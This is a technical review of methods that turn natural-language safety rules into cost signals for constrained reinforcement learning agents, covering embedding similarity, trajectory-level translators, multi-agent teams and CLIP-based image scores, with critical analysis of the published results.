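The dot product h_c · h_o multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results, and |h| is a list's length as a vector. The cosine is 24/25 = 0.96 for the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), and zero for (3, 4) and (4, −3). The cost is 1 when the cosine exceeds a threshold T, which Lou and colleagues set at 0.4 for their grid and 0.55 for their robot.

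The policy trains with PPO and the Lagrangian method. It takes the constraint's embedding as input, and the predicted costs replace the true costs in the multiplier update.

The method relies on the similar wording of a prohibition and a description of someone breaking it. "Do not step on lava" and "The agent steps on lava" have similar embeddings because both are about stepping on lava, even though one contains "not". A rule such as "Only the lava is safe" would be a problem because it also resembles the second sentence, so GPT-3.5 would first have to turn it into a list of things to avoid.

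### Five steps near the lava

Suppose a user writes "Those shoes won't survive the molten stuff", and GPT-3.5 shortens this to "Do not step on lava". The agent then takes five steps. The similarities in this table are invented, and the threshold is 0.4.

| Description of the step | Similarity | Predicted cost | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent steps onto grass | 0.21 | 0 | 0 |
| The agent steps onto the floor next to lava | 0.46 | 1 | 0 |
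| The agent steps onto lava | 0.72 | 1 | 1 |
| The agent picks up a key while standing on lava | 0.38 | 0 | 1 |
| The agent steps onto the floor | 0.12 | 0 | 0 |

The second step is a false alarm, because the agent is on safe ground but the description mentions lava and the score crosses the threshold. The method misses the violation at the fourth step because half the sentence is about the key, which pulls the embedding away from the constraint. No single threshold gets all five steps right, because the false alarm scores higher than the missed violation. Raising the threshold to 0.5 would remove the false alarm but still miss the violation, while lowering it to 0.35 would catch the violation but keep the false alarm.

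The predicted total is 2, which happens to equal the true total. The Lagrangian multiplier would therefore update correctly, but the policy would learn to avoid the edge of the lava and to pick up keys in the middle of it. Comparing predicted and true totals wouldn't reveal this error, so a cost predictor needs to be tested step by step.

Lou and colleagues did test theirs that way, on a grid with randomly scattered hazards. About 10% of the violations it predicted were false alarms (89.8% precision), and it missed about 2% of the real violations (98.0% recall).

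### As safe as an agent with the true cost

The grid task is a modified version of HazardWorld. The agent has 300 steps, and the reward for each object shrinks over time to a tenth of its starting value. In the "random" layout, hazards are scattered across the grid, as in HazardWorld. In the "longpath" layout, lava fills the grid except for one winding path. The robot task, SafetyGoal, is a version of Safety-Gymnasium's Goal with poisonous, burning, radioactive and biological hazards. It has 8, 16 or 24 hazard objects, depending on the level.

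Lou and colleagues compared their agent with plain PPO and PPO-Lagrangian, and on the robot also with CPO, another constrained training algorithm. PPO-Lagrangian and CPO received the true cost as well as the embedded sentence. Over four training runs per method, the agent with predicted costs was about as safe as the agents given the true cost, and on some tasks it was safer. The results are published as plots, so the gaps are hard to state precisely.

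Lou and colleagues suggest that false alarms explain the cases where the predicted cost gave a safer agent. The predictor may treat risky but permitted steps as violations, so the policy learns to leave a margin. On the random grid, the predictor had a recall of 98.0% and a precision of 89.8%, so it flagged 0.980/0.898 = 1.09 violations for every real one. An agent that just met its budget on predicted cost would then be about 8% below budget on true cost. This assumes the error rates stay the same during training, but they may change because a policy trained to maximise reward will drift towards any violations that the predictor misses.

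On the random grid, the agents with constraints earned more reward than plain PPO. Lou and colleagues attribute this to speed, since an agent that finishes early has less time to break the rule and collects rewards before they shrink. But plain PPO maximises the same shrinking rewards without a constraint, so its best possible policy earns at least as much as any constrained one. PPO must not have found that policy, and the cost signal may have helped the other agents mainly by making the task easier to learn.

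The longpath layout is a poor test of reading because an agent can achieve a low cost without understanding the sentence. An agent that ignored the sentence and always kept to the path would never break a rule, because there is no hazard on the path and no water or grass anywhere else. It would only lose time in the episodes when lava is allowed, so only the reward could show whether an agent takes shortcuts when it may.

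### What each language model contributes

Lou and colleagues ran most of their tests of individual components on these two layouts. On longpath, they removed GPT-3.5 and embedded the user's original sentence. The reward stayed about the same, but the average number of violations rose from 3.2 to 6.8 per episode, so shortening the sentence helps. Even 3.2 is a lot, because violations are possible only when the sentence forbids lava. If a third of the episodes forbid it, the agent steps on forbidden lava almost ten times in each of them on average.

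Another experiment replaced the BERT model with an LSTM, the older type of network that POLCO uses. Cost prediction became very poor and policy training collapsed. But an agent with the same LSTM did very well when it was given the true cost. That agent's policy only needs to tell the sentences apart, because the cost signal teaches it how to respond to each one. Predicting the cost means comparing a sentence with a description, which requires much more knowledge of language. This supports the worry that an agent trained on the true cost can seem to understand a rule when it has only learned the right response to a label.

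The comparison put the LSTM at a disadvantage, though. Lou and colleagues gave both models the same brief extra training, which used only pairs of constraints. The LSTM therefore had no training on descriptions of steps before it had to compare them with constraints, whereas the BERT model had already been trained on a large body of ordinary text.

That extra training is worth a closer look. For each pair of constraints, the model learns to minimise

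½ (Y − cos(h₁, h₂))²,

where h₁ and h₂ are the two embeddings and Y is 1 if both sentences forbid the same thing and 0 if they don't. A similarity of 0.6 adds 0.08 to the loss if the sentences agree and 0.18 if they differ. Ten rounds with 128 pairs each raised recall from 86.6% to 98.0%, so the share of missed violations fell from 13.4% to 2.0%. Precision rose only from 87.4% to 89.8%.

Lou and colleagues state that their method needs no true cost at any stage, which is correct for the cost of individual steps. But someone who knows what each sentence means has to supply Y, and this information accounts for most of the improvement in recall.

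They also asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 directly whether a description violates a constraint. On longpath, training on GPT-3.5's answers led to the lowest reward and the highest cost of the versions tested. GPT-4 missed far fewer violations, and a policy trained on its answers was fairly safe, though less safe than one trained with the similarity method. The comparison favored the similarity method, which had extra training and a threshold suited to the task, while the GPT models had only a prompt. The results are also weak evidence of how well a language model from 2026 would do.

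### Twenty sentences, three rules

Each task has 20 constraints, each a sentence naming one type of hazard to avoid. The grid has three hazard types and the robot task has four, so the 20 sentences express only three or four different rules, with an average of five to seven wordings each. The tasks include none of HazardWorld's limits on the number of visits, minimum distances or rules about order.

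Collecting more sentences would not fully remove this limitation, because the predictor compares the constraint with a single step, and "The agent steps onto lava" is the same the first time as the sixth. The predictor can't apply a rule that allows five steps on lava, or one that forbids lava only after water, however well the language models interpret the sentence.

Lou and colleagues describe their constraints as more free-form and less intuitive than those in earlier work. The individual sentences may well be harder, but HazardWorld has far more of them, written by many different people. Lou and colleagues used only 20 sentences and reported no test on sentences kept out of training, so their results can't show how well the method handles a user's own wording. The extra training may have covered every pair of sentences, since 20 sentences form 190 pairs and ten rounds of 128 random pairs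 would include each one between six and seven times on average.

Lou and colleagues also didn't run POLCO, the obvious competitor, on their tasks, so their results don't show whether a pre-trained model interprets constraints better than a small network trained for the purpose. They criticise POLCO for having to model everything in the agent's surroundings, but overlook that the labels for its interpreter come from the true constraint.

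### Who writes the descriptions

The agents in these tasks receive coloured squares or sensor readings, not sentences, so Lou and colleagues wrote a program that analyses each observation and action and uses templates to describe them in words. The templates contain expert knowledge that a normal user of the method wouldn't have.

To produce the description "The agent steps onto lava", the program has to detect that the agent is on lava, which is the test that a cost function for lava performs. In the robot task, the program needs a threshold for how close the robot must be to a burning hazard before a sentence mentions it. That threshold sets the boundary of the constraint before any language model is involved. The language models then only have to identify which of three or four hazards the user meant.

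The templates do save some work, because one description program can serve every rule about the things it describes, while each rule would need its own cost function. A user can switch from forbidding lava to forbidding grass without anyone writing new code. The saving is small with only three or four rules and grows as more are added.

A constraint can produce a cost only if the templates describe what it refers to. Lou and colleagues argue that anyone who writes a cost function needs to know all the harmful objects in advance, or an unexpected hazard may damage the agent. Their description program has the same limitation. If no template mentions puddles, "keep your feet dry" can't produce a cost, and if no template states a distance, neither can "stay two steps away from the fire". Lou and colleagues mention trained captioning models as an alternative to templates, and later researchers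 have used models that take camera images as input. Such a model would have to detect the puddle on its own, which is much harder than matching its name.

### Matching a whole trajectory to a sentence

Dong, Zhu and colleagues wrote more than 200 text constraints of four types for *From Text to Trajectory* (NeurIPS 2024), which deals with rules that no single step can break by itself. Three of the types resemble HazardWorld's limits on visits, minimum distances and rules about order. The fourth requires arithmetic. One example gives the agent 20 health points and takes away 3 for each step on lava and 2 for each step on grass, while water restores 1. Six steps on lava leave the agent with 2 points, and a seventh is fatal unless the agent has visited water in between.

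The Trajectory-level Textual Constraints Translator (TTCT) has one network for trajectories and another for sentences, and both produce embeddings of the same length. The trajectory network is a transformer that produces an embedding H_t after each step t, based on all the steps so far. A BERT model produces the sentence's embedding L. TTCT predicts a violation when the similarity between H_t and L reaches a threshold.

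BERT wasn't trained on lists of observations and actions, so the two networks have to be trained to produce matching outputs. Each training pair contains a constraint and a trajectory whose last step breaks it. TTCT processes 194 pairs at a time and compares every trajectory with every constraint. Training raises the similarity between a trajectory and the constraints it breaks, and lowers it for the rest. A trajectory may break several constraints at once, such as "do not touch lava" and "after stepping on water, do not touch lava", and training has to treat all of them as matches.

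This teaches TTCT which rule a trajectory has broken, but not when. A second term in the training compares the steps within a single trajectory. Let p_t be the share of the total similarity that belongs to step t, calculated so that the shares add up to 1. For a trajectory with T steps, the term is

−(1/T) × [log(1 − p₁) + … + log(1 − p_{T−1}) + log p_T].

The value is small when the last step has nearly all the similarity. In a four-step trajectory, it is 0.56 when each step has a share of 0.25, and 0.11 when the shares are 0.05, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.80. TTCT thus learns that visiting lava five times is allowed under "no more than five times", and that the sixth visit breaks the rule.

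The policy also needs a memory to follow rules about the order of events. Dong and colleagues give it copies of both networks, which continue to train with the policy. The originals stay fixed and only predict costs, so training the policy can't lower the predicted costs by changing the predictor.

### Dividing one violation among many steps

When a constraint depends on the order of events, the step that leads to a violation may come long before the violation itself. An agent that must not step on grass after touching lava gets no cost when it touches the lava, and a cost of 1 when it later reaches the grass. It then needs many failed attempts to learn that touching the lava contributed to the violation. Dong and colleagues therefore added a component to TTCT that assigns part of the cost to the earlier steps.

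This part predicts a total for the sentence, Ĉ(y), which depends only on the wording of the rule y. It also predicts a cost ĉ_t between 0 and 1 for each step, based on the sentence and on H_t multiplied by a weight that grows with the similarity between them. Both predictions train together to minimise

(ĉ₁ + ĉ₂ + … + ĉ_{T−1} − Ĉ(y))².

For example, the rule could be "After you touch lava, don't step on grass", applied to an invented six-step trajectory with an invented total Ĉ(y) of 0.50.

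| Step | Grass | Floor | Lava | Floor | Floor | Grass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True cost | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| TTCT's cost | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 1 |

The costs before the violation add up to 0.50, as intended. Most of that total is assigned to the lava, which gives the policy an incentive to avoid the lava long before it reaches the grass. An agent trained on the true cost receives only the cost of 1 at the end.

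The formula doesn't guarantee such a sensible division, because five equal costs of 0.10 would also add up to 0.50 and give a loss of zero. The data doesn't fix the total either. TTCT predicts both sides of the equation, so the loss would also be close to zero if both sides were close to zero. Any useful pattern must come from the embeddings and the weights.

Dong and colleagues show three examples in which the pattern looks right. Under the rule about lava and grass, steps on lava had relatively high costs, and the cost rose slightly as the agent later approached the grass. Under a rule that allowed eight steps on lava, the eighth had the highest cost before the violation. In the example with health points, steps on lava cost more than steps on grass, which Dong and colleagues take as a sign that TTCT recognised that lava does more damage. But the agent stepped on grass at steps 3 to 5 and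 on lava at steps 13 and 14, and they also report that costs rise as the agent gets closer to breaking the rule, so the difference could be due to timing alone. An example with the lava first would separate the two explanations.

Dividing the cost also changes the rule. The sentence allows the agent to touch lava as long as no grass follows, but the agent incurs a cost for touching lava even if it never goes near grass again. The learned cost is therefore stricter than the true constraint, similar to the effect of false alarms in Lou and colleagues' method.

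### Fewer violations than with the true cost

Dong and colleagues trained policies on a 12 × 12 HazardWorld grid and on a version of SafetyGoal, using three constrained training algorithms. An episode ends as soon as the agent breaks the rule, so the average cost equals the violation rate. The table gives average reward, then violation rate. In the middle column, TTCT predicts a cost only for the violation itself.

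| Task and algorithm | True cost | TTCT without divided cost | Complete TTCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, PPO-Lagrangian | 2.71 / 61% | 2.57 / 56% | 2.70 / 28% |
| Grid, CPPO-PID | 2.00 / 40% | 2.00 / 52% | 2.01 / 28% |
| Grid, FOCOPS | 1.53 / 58% | 0.79 / 43% | 1.52 / 48% |
| Robot, PPO-Lagrangian | 0.22 / 26% | −0.62 / 35% | 0.23 / 19% |
| Robot, CPPO-PID | 0.35 / 35% | −0.08 / 29% | 0.36 / 11% |
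| Robot, FOCOPS | −0.63 / 41% | −0.63 / 23% | 0.02 / 10% |

The complete version of TTCT has a lower violation rate than the true cost in all six rows, by a factor of four in the last one. Most of the improvement seems to come from giving the agent feedback earlier. It doesn't come from recognising violations better than the simulator does, because without the divided cost (middle column), TTCT has a lower violation rate than the true cost in four rows and a higher one in two.

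The true cost could also be divided among steps, but Dong and colleagues didn't test that, so the table's comparison varies both the source of the cost and its timing. The agents given the true cost were also weak baselines. On the robot task, CPPO-PID and FOCOPS broke the rule in 35% and 41% of episodes despite receiving the true cost, while plain PPO, which ignores the rule, broke it in 32%. The true cost did help on the grid, where plain PPO broke the rule in 88% of episodes.

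The average rewards for the true cost and the complete TTCT are strangely close, differing by exactly 0.01 in five of the six rows, although the spread between runs is as high as 0.77. Dong and colleagues would get this pattern if they chose policies with matching rewards for the comparison, but they don't describe doing so. If they did choose policies this way, the table compares violation rates at equal reward, which is reasonable but doesn't show the usual results of the two kinds of training.

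Even the best grid agents broke the rule in 28% of episodes. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't eliminate violations and that TTCT recognises them slightly less well in very long trajectories.

### Labels in the form of sentences

*From Text to Trajectory* presents the text as both the constraint and the training signal, replacing a hand-designed cost function. To produce the training data, a program analysed the trajectories of a randomly moving agent and described them with templates. To pair a trajectory with "Do not cross lava more than five times", the program has to count the crossings and find the sixth. The resulting sentence contains the same information as a true cost of 1 at that step.

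Training also requires a correct label for every combination of trajectory and sentence in a batch, because a trajectory may break the rules of other pairs. A batch of 194 pairs has 194 × 194 = 37,636 combinations. Dong and colleagues criticise POLCO for requiring labels on the hazardous items in every observation. TTCT instead uses labels on whole trajectories, which take less work to produce, but someone still has to know when each rule has been broken.

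| Method | Expert knowledge supplied by the designers | Where the method uses it |
|---|---|---|
| POLCO | forbidden squares and budgets for the training sentences | training the interpreter |
| Lou and colleagues | templates for each step, and which sentences forbid the same thing | templates at every step, sentence pairs in the extra training |
| TTCT | templates for trajectories, and which trajectories break which rules | training the translator |

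Unlike the method of Lou and colleagues, TTCT needs templates only to create the training data, and afterwards processes the agent's observations and actions directly. A robot could therefore use it where nobody has written a description program, provided the robot's sensor readings resemble those in the training data.

The agent may also learn about the true constraint from when episodes end. In these tasks, breaking the rule ends the episode, and the agent loses any reward it could still have collected. Dong and colleagues explain that the simulator's own checks are not used when TTCT predicts the costs, but they do not say what ends the episode in that case. If the simulator still ended it at each true violation, the agent could learn about the rule from the lost reward. Plain PPO's violation rate of 88% on the grid suggests that losing the reward is a weak deterrent by itself, though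 it could still help an agent that also receives predicted costs.

### New trajectories, familiar sentences

On test data, TTCT recognised 98.2% of violations, and 80.8% of its alarms were correct. Its accuracy was 98%, but these figures imply that only about 8% of the test combinations were violations, so always answering "no violation" would have given an accuracy of about 92%. Dong and colleagues also chose the threshold that best separated violations from other cases, which again requires the true answers.

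The test shows that TTCT can handle new trajectories, but not whether it can handle new rules. Dong and colleagues randomly assigned 80% of the pairs to training and 20% to testing. There were only a little over 200 sentences and many trajectories, so nearly every test sentence would also appear in training with a different trajectory. HazardWorld's test did use wordings that were absent from training.

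Dong and colleagues also claim that TTCT can adapt to a changed constraint without further training. To test this, they used the version trained on the grid to predict costs in LavaWall, where a wall of lava with a single opening separates the agent from its reward. A policy trained on the predicted costs broke the rule about as rarely as one trained on the true cost. What TTCT had learned about lava therefore transferred to a new layout, but lava and rules about lava were already in its training data.

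A test of unseen constraints would keep some rules out of training. The sentences about health points would be ideal, because changing the damage from 3 points to 5 creates a new rule whose effect is easy to calculate. An agent with 20 points would then survive three steps on lava and die on the fourth. TTCT should predict this if it has learned to use the numbers in the sentence, but if it has only learned to recognise its training sentences, it will probably still predict that the agent survives six steps.

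## Text constraints for teams and for agents with cameras, 2024 to 2026

The LaMaSafe benchmark gives several agents the same sentence, whereas each sentence in HazardWorld and the tasks adapted from it binds a single agent. Wang, Fang and colleagues (2024) introduced LaMaSafe in *Safe Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints*, and the version they presented in 2026 at AAAI, an AI conference, adds a driving task. LaMaSafe's own learner, SMALL, extends Lou and colleagues' method to teams, and Ziyan Wang and Yali Du worked on both methods.

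### Three tasks and very few rules

| Task | Learning agents | What earns reward | What incurs a cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 2 | finding one's own ball, worth up to 3 points and less as time passes | entering a forbidden material, colliding with the other agent |
| Goal | 2, or 4 in one test | moving to a target | touching a forbidden object, coming within a metre of another robot |
| Highway | 5, among 5 other cars | not crashing, driving fast (up to 30 m/s) | breaking a traffic rule (1), crashing (5) |

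The grid has the same two kinds of layout as Lou and colleagues' version, but each agent has its own safe path through the lava. In Goal, the agents control simple point robots, cars or four-legged ants at three levels of difficulty. The highway task uses four rules from the UK's Highway Code. Wang and colleagues give "keep left unless overtaking" as an example of a traffic rule that is hard to turn into a cost function, because it depends on what the driver is doing.

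The 2024 version lists 83 sentences for the grid and 86 for Goal. Wang and colleagues say the sentences came from people, but they don't explain who wrote them or how the team collected them. All 83 grid sentences allow lava and grass, forbid water and warn against collisions. Many are nearly identical, and one appears three times word for word. In Goal, 50 sentences forbid blue circles. The other 36 are figurative, such as "Do not tread where the clouds have settled on the ground." The scoring treats these as referring to the same blue circles, which few people would guess from the sentence alone. Every Goal sentence also warns against collisions.

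If the lists are complete, each of these two tasks has only one pair of rules. HazardWorld has 18 different budgetary rules, and even the 20 sentences used by Lou and colleagues express three or four. A team in LaMaSafe could then ignore the sentence and learn to avoid water or blue circles in every episode. On the grid's lava layout, the listed sentences would forbid no squares, because they allow lava and the layout contains no water. Wang and colleagues state that some constraints forbid lava there, so the experiments may have used sentences missing from the list.

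### From one sentence to several costs

SMALL predicts a separate cost for each agent at each step. Like Lou and colleagues' method, it compares BERT embeddings of the shortened rule and of a written description of the agent's situation. Its main addition is a second language model that takes the rule and one agent's description and outputs whether that agent has broken the rule. If the output is yes, the predicted cost is the similarity between the two embeddings; otherwise it is zero.

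Before policy training, Wang and colleagues fine-tune the BERT model on sets of three sentences. The first two forbid the same thing and the third forbids something else. Training minimises

max(0, α + distance(1, 2) − distance(1, 3)),

where α is the margin by which the third sentence should be further away. For example, with an invented margin of 0.5 and distances of 0.2 and 0.4, the loss is 0.3. It reaches zero once the third sentence is at least 0.7 away. The training uses sentences that don't appear in policy training, but someone still has to know which of them agree.

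The policies then train on the predicted costs with the Lagrangian method, here combined with MAPPO and HAPPO, two versions of PPO for teams.

SMALL still depends on a hand-written program for its descriptions. In the 2024 version, the grid program covers four situations: the agent is on a safe square, on a hazard, next to a hazard or next to a ball. Neither the descriptions nor the text the program derives them from mentions the other agent, so the language models could not detect a collision, even though every constraint sentence forbids one. The 2026 version lists the states of neighbouring agents among the things its templates can describe, which would solve this problem.

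### Safer than agents without a cost

The most detailed results are for two ant robots on the easiest level of Goal. The table gives averages over three training runs.

| Agent | Reward | True cost |
|---|---|---|
| HAPPO, no cost signal | 12.5 ± 2.4 | 22.4 ± 4.0 |
| SMALL with HAPPO | 11.6 ± 2.1 | 5.8 ± 4.2 |
| SMALL, random numbers instead of the sentence's embedding | 13.9 ± 2.7 | 34.5 ± 5.8 |
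| SMALL, no fine-tuning of the BERT model | 6.3 ± 3.4 | 10.5 ± 3.9 |
| SMALL, unfiltered descriptions | 7.9 ± 3.1 | 9.6 ± 4.0 |
| SMALL, no yes-or-no question | 5.1 ± 1.5 | 4.8 ± 1.1 |

SMALL reduced the cost by about three quarters and lost little reward. Removing the yes-or-no question left the cost about the same but cut the reward by more than half, so similarity alone made the agents too cautious. On the highway, the 2026 version reports markedly fewer violations for all four rules, but 10–15% less reward in some cases.

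However, HAPPO is a weak baseline because its training doesn't penalise violations, even though it receives the sentence's embedding as an input. All the baselines in the 2026 version have this limitation. The 2024 version includes one comparison with agents that received the true cost, for four ants on the hardest level. Wang and colleagues report that most versions of SMALL did about as well as these agents or slightly worse. They published this result only as a plot, and the 2026 version omits it.

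Wang and colleagues say the test with random numbers confirms that SMALL's advantage comes from understanding language. But SMALL uses the embedding both as an input to the policy and to predict costs. A random list of numbers has little similarity to any description, so the predicted cost would have been close to zero throughout training. The test therefore shows that SMALL needs a meaningful embedding to predict costs, but not whether the policy uses the sentence. Testing that would require randomising only the policy's input and using sentences that express different rules.

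The two versions also differ in some details. The 2024 version gives Llama3-8B as an example of the model that answers the yes-or-no question, while the 2026 version names Qwen3-0.6B, which is less than a tenth of the size. Yet the table results that appear in both versions are identical after rounding. Cost in Goal counts only contact with hazards in the 2024 version but also includes collisions in the 2026 version. If the older description is correct, the published costs for Goal don't measure the part of the rule that concerns the team. The 2026 formula for reward in Goal can never give a positive number, so it can't have produced an average reward of 11.6.

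### What changes when a sentence binds several agents

An agent can always obey "don't step on water" by itself, but whether it obeys "don't collide with other robots" also depends on what the others do, because one may drive into it while it is standing still. LaMaSafe's simulator penalises both robots in a collision. This gives both a reason to keep clear, but it also penalises a robot that did nothing wrong. While one robot learns how much room to leave, the others are changing their behaviour, so a distance that was safe earlier in training may stop being safe.

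The budget also becomes ambiguous. SMALL adds up the predicted costs of all agents and adjusts a single multiplier λ for the total. If two robots have a total cost limit of 10, they satisfy it when each has a cost of 5, but also when one has 10 and the other has 0. A user who writes "you may cross the water five times" might mean five crossings for each robot or five for the team, and the cost function can encode only one of these meanings.

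Even a small chance of error adds up in a team. If each of five cars independently obeys a rule in 95% of episodes, all five obey it in only about 77% of them (0.95⁵).

Traffic rules are harder to check because one sentence can impose different duties on different agents. "Yield to vehicles merging from the right" requires one car to slow down and gives the other priority. The language model that checks for violations must therefore identify each car's role using only the description it receives.

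SMALL checks each agent separately, so it can't detect violations of some rules, however good its language models are. For example, a rule might allow at most two robots in a corridor. If three are in it but each description covers only one robot and its immediate surroundings, no single description shows the violation. LaMaSafe doesn't test this kind of rule. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that its constraints are mostly local or between pairs of agents, and suggest adding constraints on team formations, shared resources and traffic flow.

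### Cameras instead of descriptions

Wang and colleagues also call their description program brittle because it stops working when the format of the observations changes. They suggest replacing it with a model that connects images directly to language. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, does this by giving an image and a sentence similar embeddings when the sentence fits the image. In principle, a program could compare each camera frame with "the racecar is about to crash into the barrier" and use the similarity as a warning, so nobody would have to write code that measures the distance to the barrier and puts it into words.

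Several groups have used vision-language models in this way. In *VLM-SAFE* (2025), Qu, Huang and colleagues use one to guide driving policies that learn inside a world model. The most thorough tests come from three papers that Samuel Tetteh and Cody Fleming of Iowa State University published within five months. In *Seeing Before Colliding* (June 2026), they claimed that CLIP detects danger before a collision and that this makes agents safer. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL: Safety Gains Without Anticipation* (September 2026) withdraws the claim that CLIP detects danger before a collision.

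### Where the image scores enter training

The agents in the September study receive the true cost throughout training, and it alone defines the constraint. CLIP's scores are an addition, so the study doesn't test whether they could replace a cost signal. The policy drives using a list of numbers about the car and its surroundings, and only CLIP receives the rendered frames.

CLIP compares each frame with four positive captions, such as "the car is making safe forward progress along the road", and four negative ones, such as "the car is about to crash into another vehicle". Tetteh and Fleming average the similarities within each group to get u⁺ and u⁻, then rescale both to between 0 and 1. The two scores are then used at different points in training.

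The positive score becomes a bonus in the reward,

bonus = 0.1 × κ × (u⁺ + 1)/2, with κ = |2σ(100(u⁺ − u⁻)) − 1|.

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The weight κ, called the confidence gate, is near 1 when one group of captions fits much better than the other and near 0 when both fit equally well.

Because of the absolute value, κ doesn't depend on which group of captions fits the frame better. For example, an invented frame with similarities of 0.28 to the positive captions and 0.25 to the negative ones has a κ of 0.91 and a bonus of 0.058. If the two similarities are swapped, so that the frame looks more like a crash, κ is still 0.91 and the bonus is 0.057. An agent can hardly learn to avoid crashes from a difference of 0.001. In a check on the hardest driving task, the median κ was between 0.90 and 0.98, so the bonus was nearly the same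 at every step.

The negative score enters the multiplier update. Instead of the usual gap J − d between average cost and budget, Tetteh and Fleming use

(J − d) + 0.01 × (average negative score − 0.5).

The negative score lies between 0 and 1, so the added term cannot exceed 0.005 in either direction. In 8,572 rounds of training, the median gap between cost and budget was 15.2, about 3,000 times that limit. When Tetteh and Fleming replayed the recorded updates without the added term, λ changed by at most 0.00036.

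A larger weight would not have solved the problem, because the negative score in the update is an average over all the episodes in 20,000 training steps. A warning is useful because it comes just before a collision, and averaging discards this timing. Tetteh and Fleming point out that even a perfect danger detector would lose its advance warning here.

### A gain without anticipation

The main experiments use MetaDrive, a driving simulator, at three levels of increasing traffic and map size. They also include a Bullet Safety-Gym task in which a car must reach a goal without touching puddles or a moving box. The baseline is the Lagrangian version of PPO without CLIP. When the budget is 25, an episode counts as a catastrophe if its total cost exceeds 100.

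| Task | Training runs per method | Catastrophes without CLIP | Catastrophes with CLIP | 95% interval for the difference, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaDrive Easy | 3 | 14.0% | 32.7% | +5.3 to +35.3 |
| MetaDrive Medium | 5 | 26.0% | 28.0% | −8.8 to +14.0 |
| MetaDrive Hard | 10 | 31.6% | 19.4% | −21.8 to −3.2 |
| Bullet | 6 | 13.2% | 12.7% | −3.1 to +1.9 |

The "safety gain" in the subtitle is the reduction in catastrophe rate on MetaDrive Hard, from 31.6% to 19.4%. In nine of the ten pairs of training runs, the run with CLIP had fewer catastrophes. On Easy, however, the rate more than doubled with CLIP, and Tetteh and Fleming have not found the cause. The size of the gain on Hard is uncertain, because when they retrained the CLIP agents with the same settings, the overall catastrophe rate differed by 8.2 percentage points.

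Part of the gain may come from driving less. On Hard, 28.6% of the CLIP agents' episodes had no cost and a return below 20, compared with 5.2% for the baseline. The bonus could encourage this if episodes end when the car arrives, because a car that takes longer receives the bonus more times.

"Without anticipation" means that CLIP's scores did not rise before collisions, and that the multiplier term meant to convey them had practically no effect. Tetteh and Fleming tested the scores on FormulaOne, a Safety-Gymnasium task in which a race car follows a walled track. They took frames without contact from 360 episodes and tested whether the scores could distinguish frames shortly before a collision from the rest, using six limits between 1 and 40 steps for "shortly before". They measured this by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen frame from before a collision has a higher score than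 a randomly chosen other frame, which is 0.5 for a useless score.

All 96 AUCs were below 0.5, with values from 0.149 to 0.497. Counting the steps since the start of the episode did better, at 0.512 to 0.614. These results rule out the expected warning, in which the negative score rises as the car approaches the barrier. A program could still use a score with an AUC far below 0.5 as a warning, because such a score tends to fall before a collision. Tetteh and Fleming measured timing only on FormulaOne, not on MetaDrive, where the safety gain occurred.

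The exact wording of the captions seems to matter little. On MetaDrive Hard, the catastrophe rate was 19.4% with the original captions, 22.2% with two generic ones ("the car is driving safely" and "the car is in an unsafe situation"), and 20.4% with more specific descriptions of the car's actions.

### Why the June results looked better

The June paper reported that CLIP reduced catastrophes on MetaDrive Medium from 41% to 26% in scenarios the agent had not trained on. The September study found no reduction on Medium. It also found that the test scenarios overlapped with the training set, because the simulator maps test number 10,000 + i to training scenario i. The two evaluations also differ in their trained policies, number of episodes and handling of traffic, so the overlap may not explain the whole difference between their results.

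On FormulaOne, the June paper reported returns of about 64 for agents that received CLIP's full bonus and below 2 for agents without CLIP, and concluded that the bonus was the main reason for good performance. But those returns included the bonus. With a typical positive score of 0.64, the bonus adds up to 0.1 × 0.64 × 1,000 = 64 over a 1,000-step episode, whether or not the car makes progress. In September, Tetteh and Fleming evaluated one group of CLIP agents on the task's own reward, and the return fell from 31.8 to 0.06.

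None of the FormulaOne agents learned to drive the track. In 1,000 test episodes, no car completed any of the seven stages, and the agents with lower costs mostly covered less distance. The best CLIP agent in the June paper barely left the start, although the paper described it as the only one to combine a substantial return with a cost within the budget.

### What the score responds to

In *It Is Not Seeing the Hazard* (October 2026), Tetteh and Fleming looked into why CLIP's scores fall before a collision. They ran CLIP on recordings of policies that had never received its scores, so the scores could not have influenced the driving. Across 130 collisions on FormulaOne, κ began to fall about 20 steps, or 0.8 seconds, before contact.

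κ fell by 1.37 standard deviations when hazards were far away and by only 0.34 when they were near, which could be due to chance. A hazard detector should react most strongly when an obstacle is close. Captions about the car's position on the track reacted before collisions, but the two that mention a collision without describing the track showed no clear reaction.

When Tetteh and Fleming negated the four positive captions, so that they no longer described safe driving, the score still fell before collisions, almost exactly as it had with the original captions. With captions about unrelated scenes, the score rose instead. All eight original captions describe a race car on a track, and this shared content alone accounts for 73% of the effect. They conclude that the score mainly measures how much a frame looks like a race car on a track. It falls when the car turns sideways or leaves its line,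 which often happens before a collision even if no obstacle is in view.

This is a form of anticipation, but it depends on the camera. On FormulaOne, only the driver's view gave a clear signal. On Safety-Gymnasium's Goal task, only the views from above did, and on its Button task, three of four views did. On MetaDrive, the view from above used in training gave no signal before 416 collisions. An engineer would therefore need recordings of collisions to test cameras on before choosing one for a new task.

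The choice of model and captions also matters. With the same captions, a larger version of CLIP gave a negative score that did rise before collisions. The smaller version's negative score also rose before collisions when Tetteh and Fleming replaced the eight captions with one label for safe driving and one for danger. In the smaller model, the original positive captions are about as similar to the negative captions as they are to each other, so the two scores can't move far apart.

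The October study also repeated the training on MetaDrive Hard with κ fixed at a constant value. The catastrophe rate stayed about as low as with the normal κ, differing by 1.6 percentage points, so the gain doesn't require a gate that responds to the current frame. The positive score presumably still varied between frames, so a stricter test would give the same bonus at every step to check whether the images contribute to the gain.

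### Inferring a rule in words

The agents in these experiments receive their sentences or captions from people. In *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents*, Chua, Wang and Yao (2025) instead propose a learner that would study demonstrations in text and infer the constraint in words. This would combine research on inferred constraints with research on natural-language constraints. A person could read and correct the inferred sentence, which is hardly possible with the weights of a neural network.

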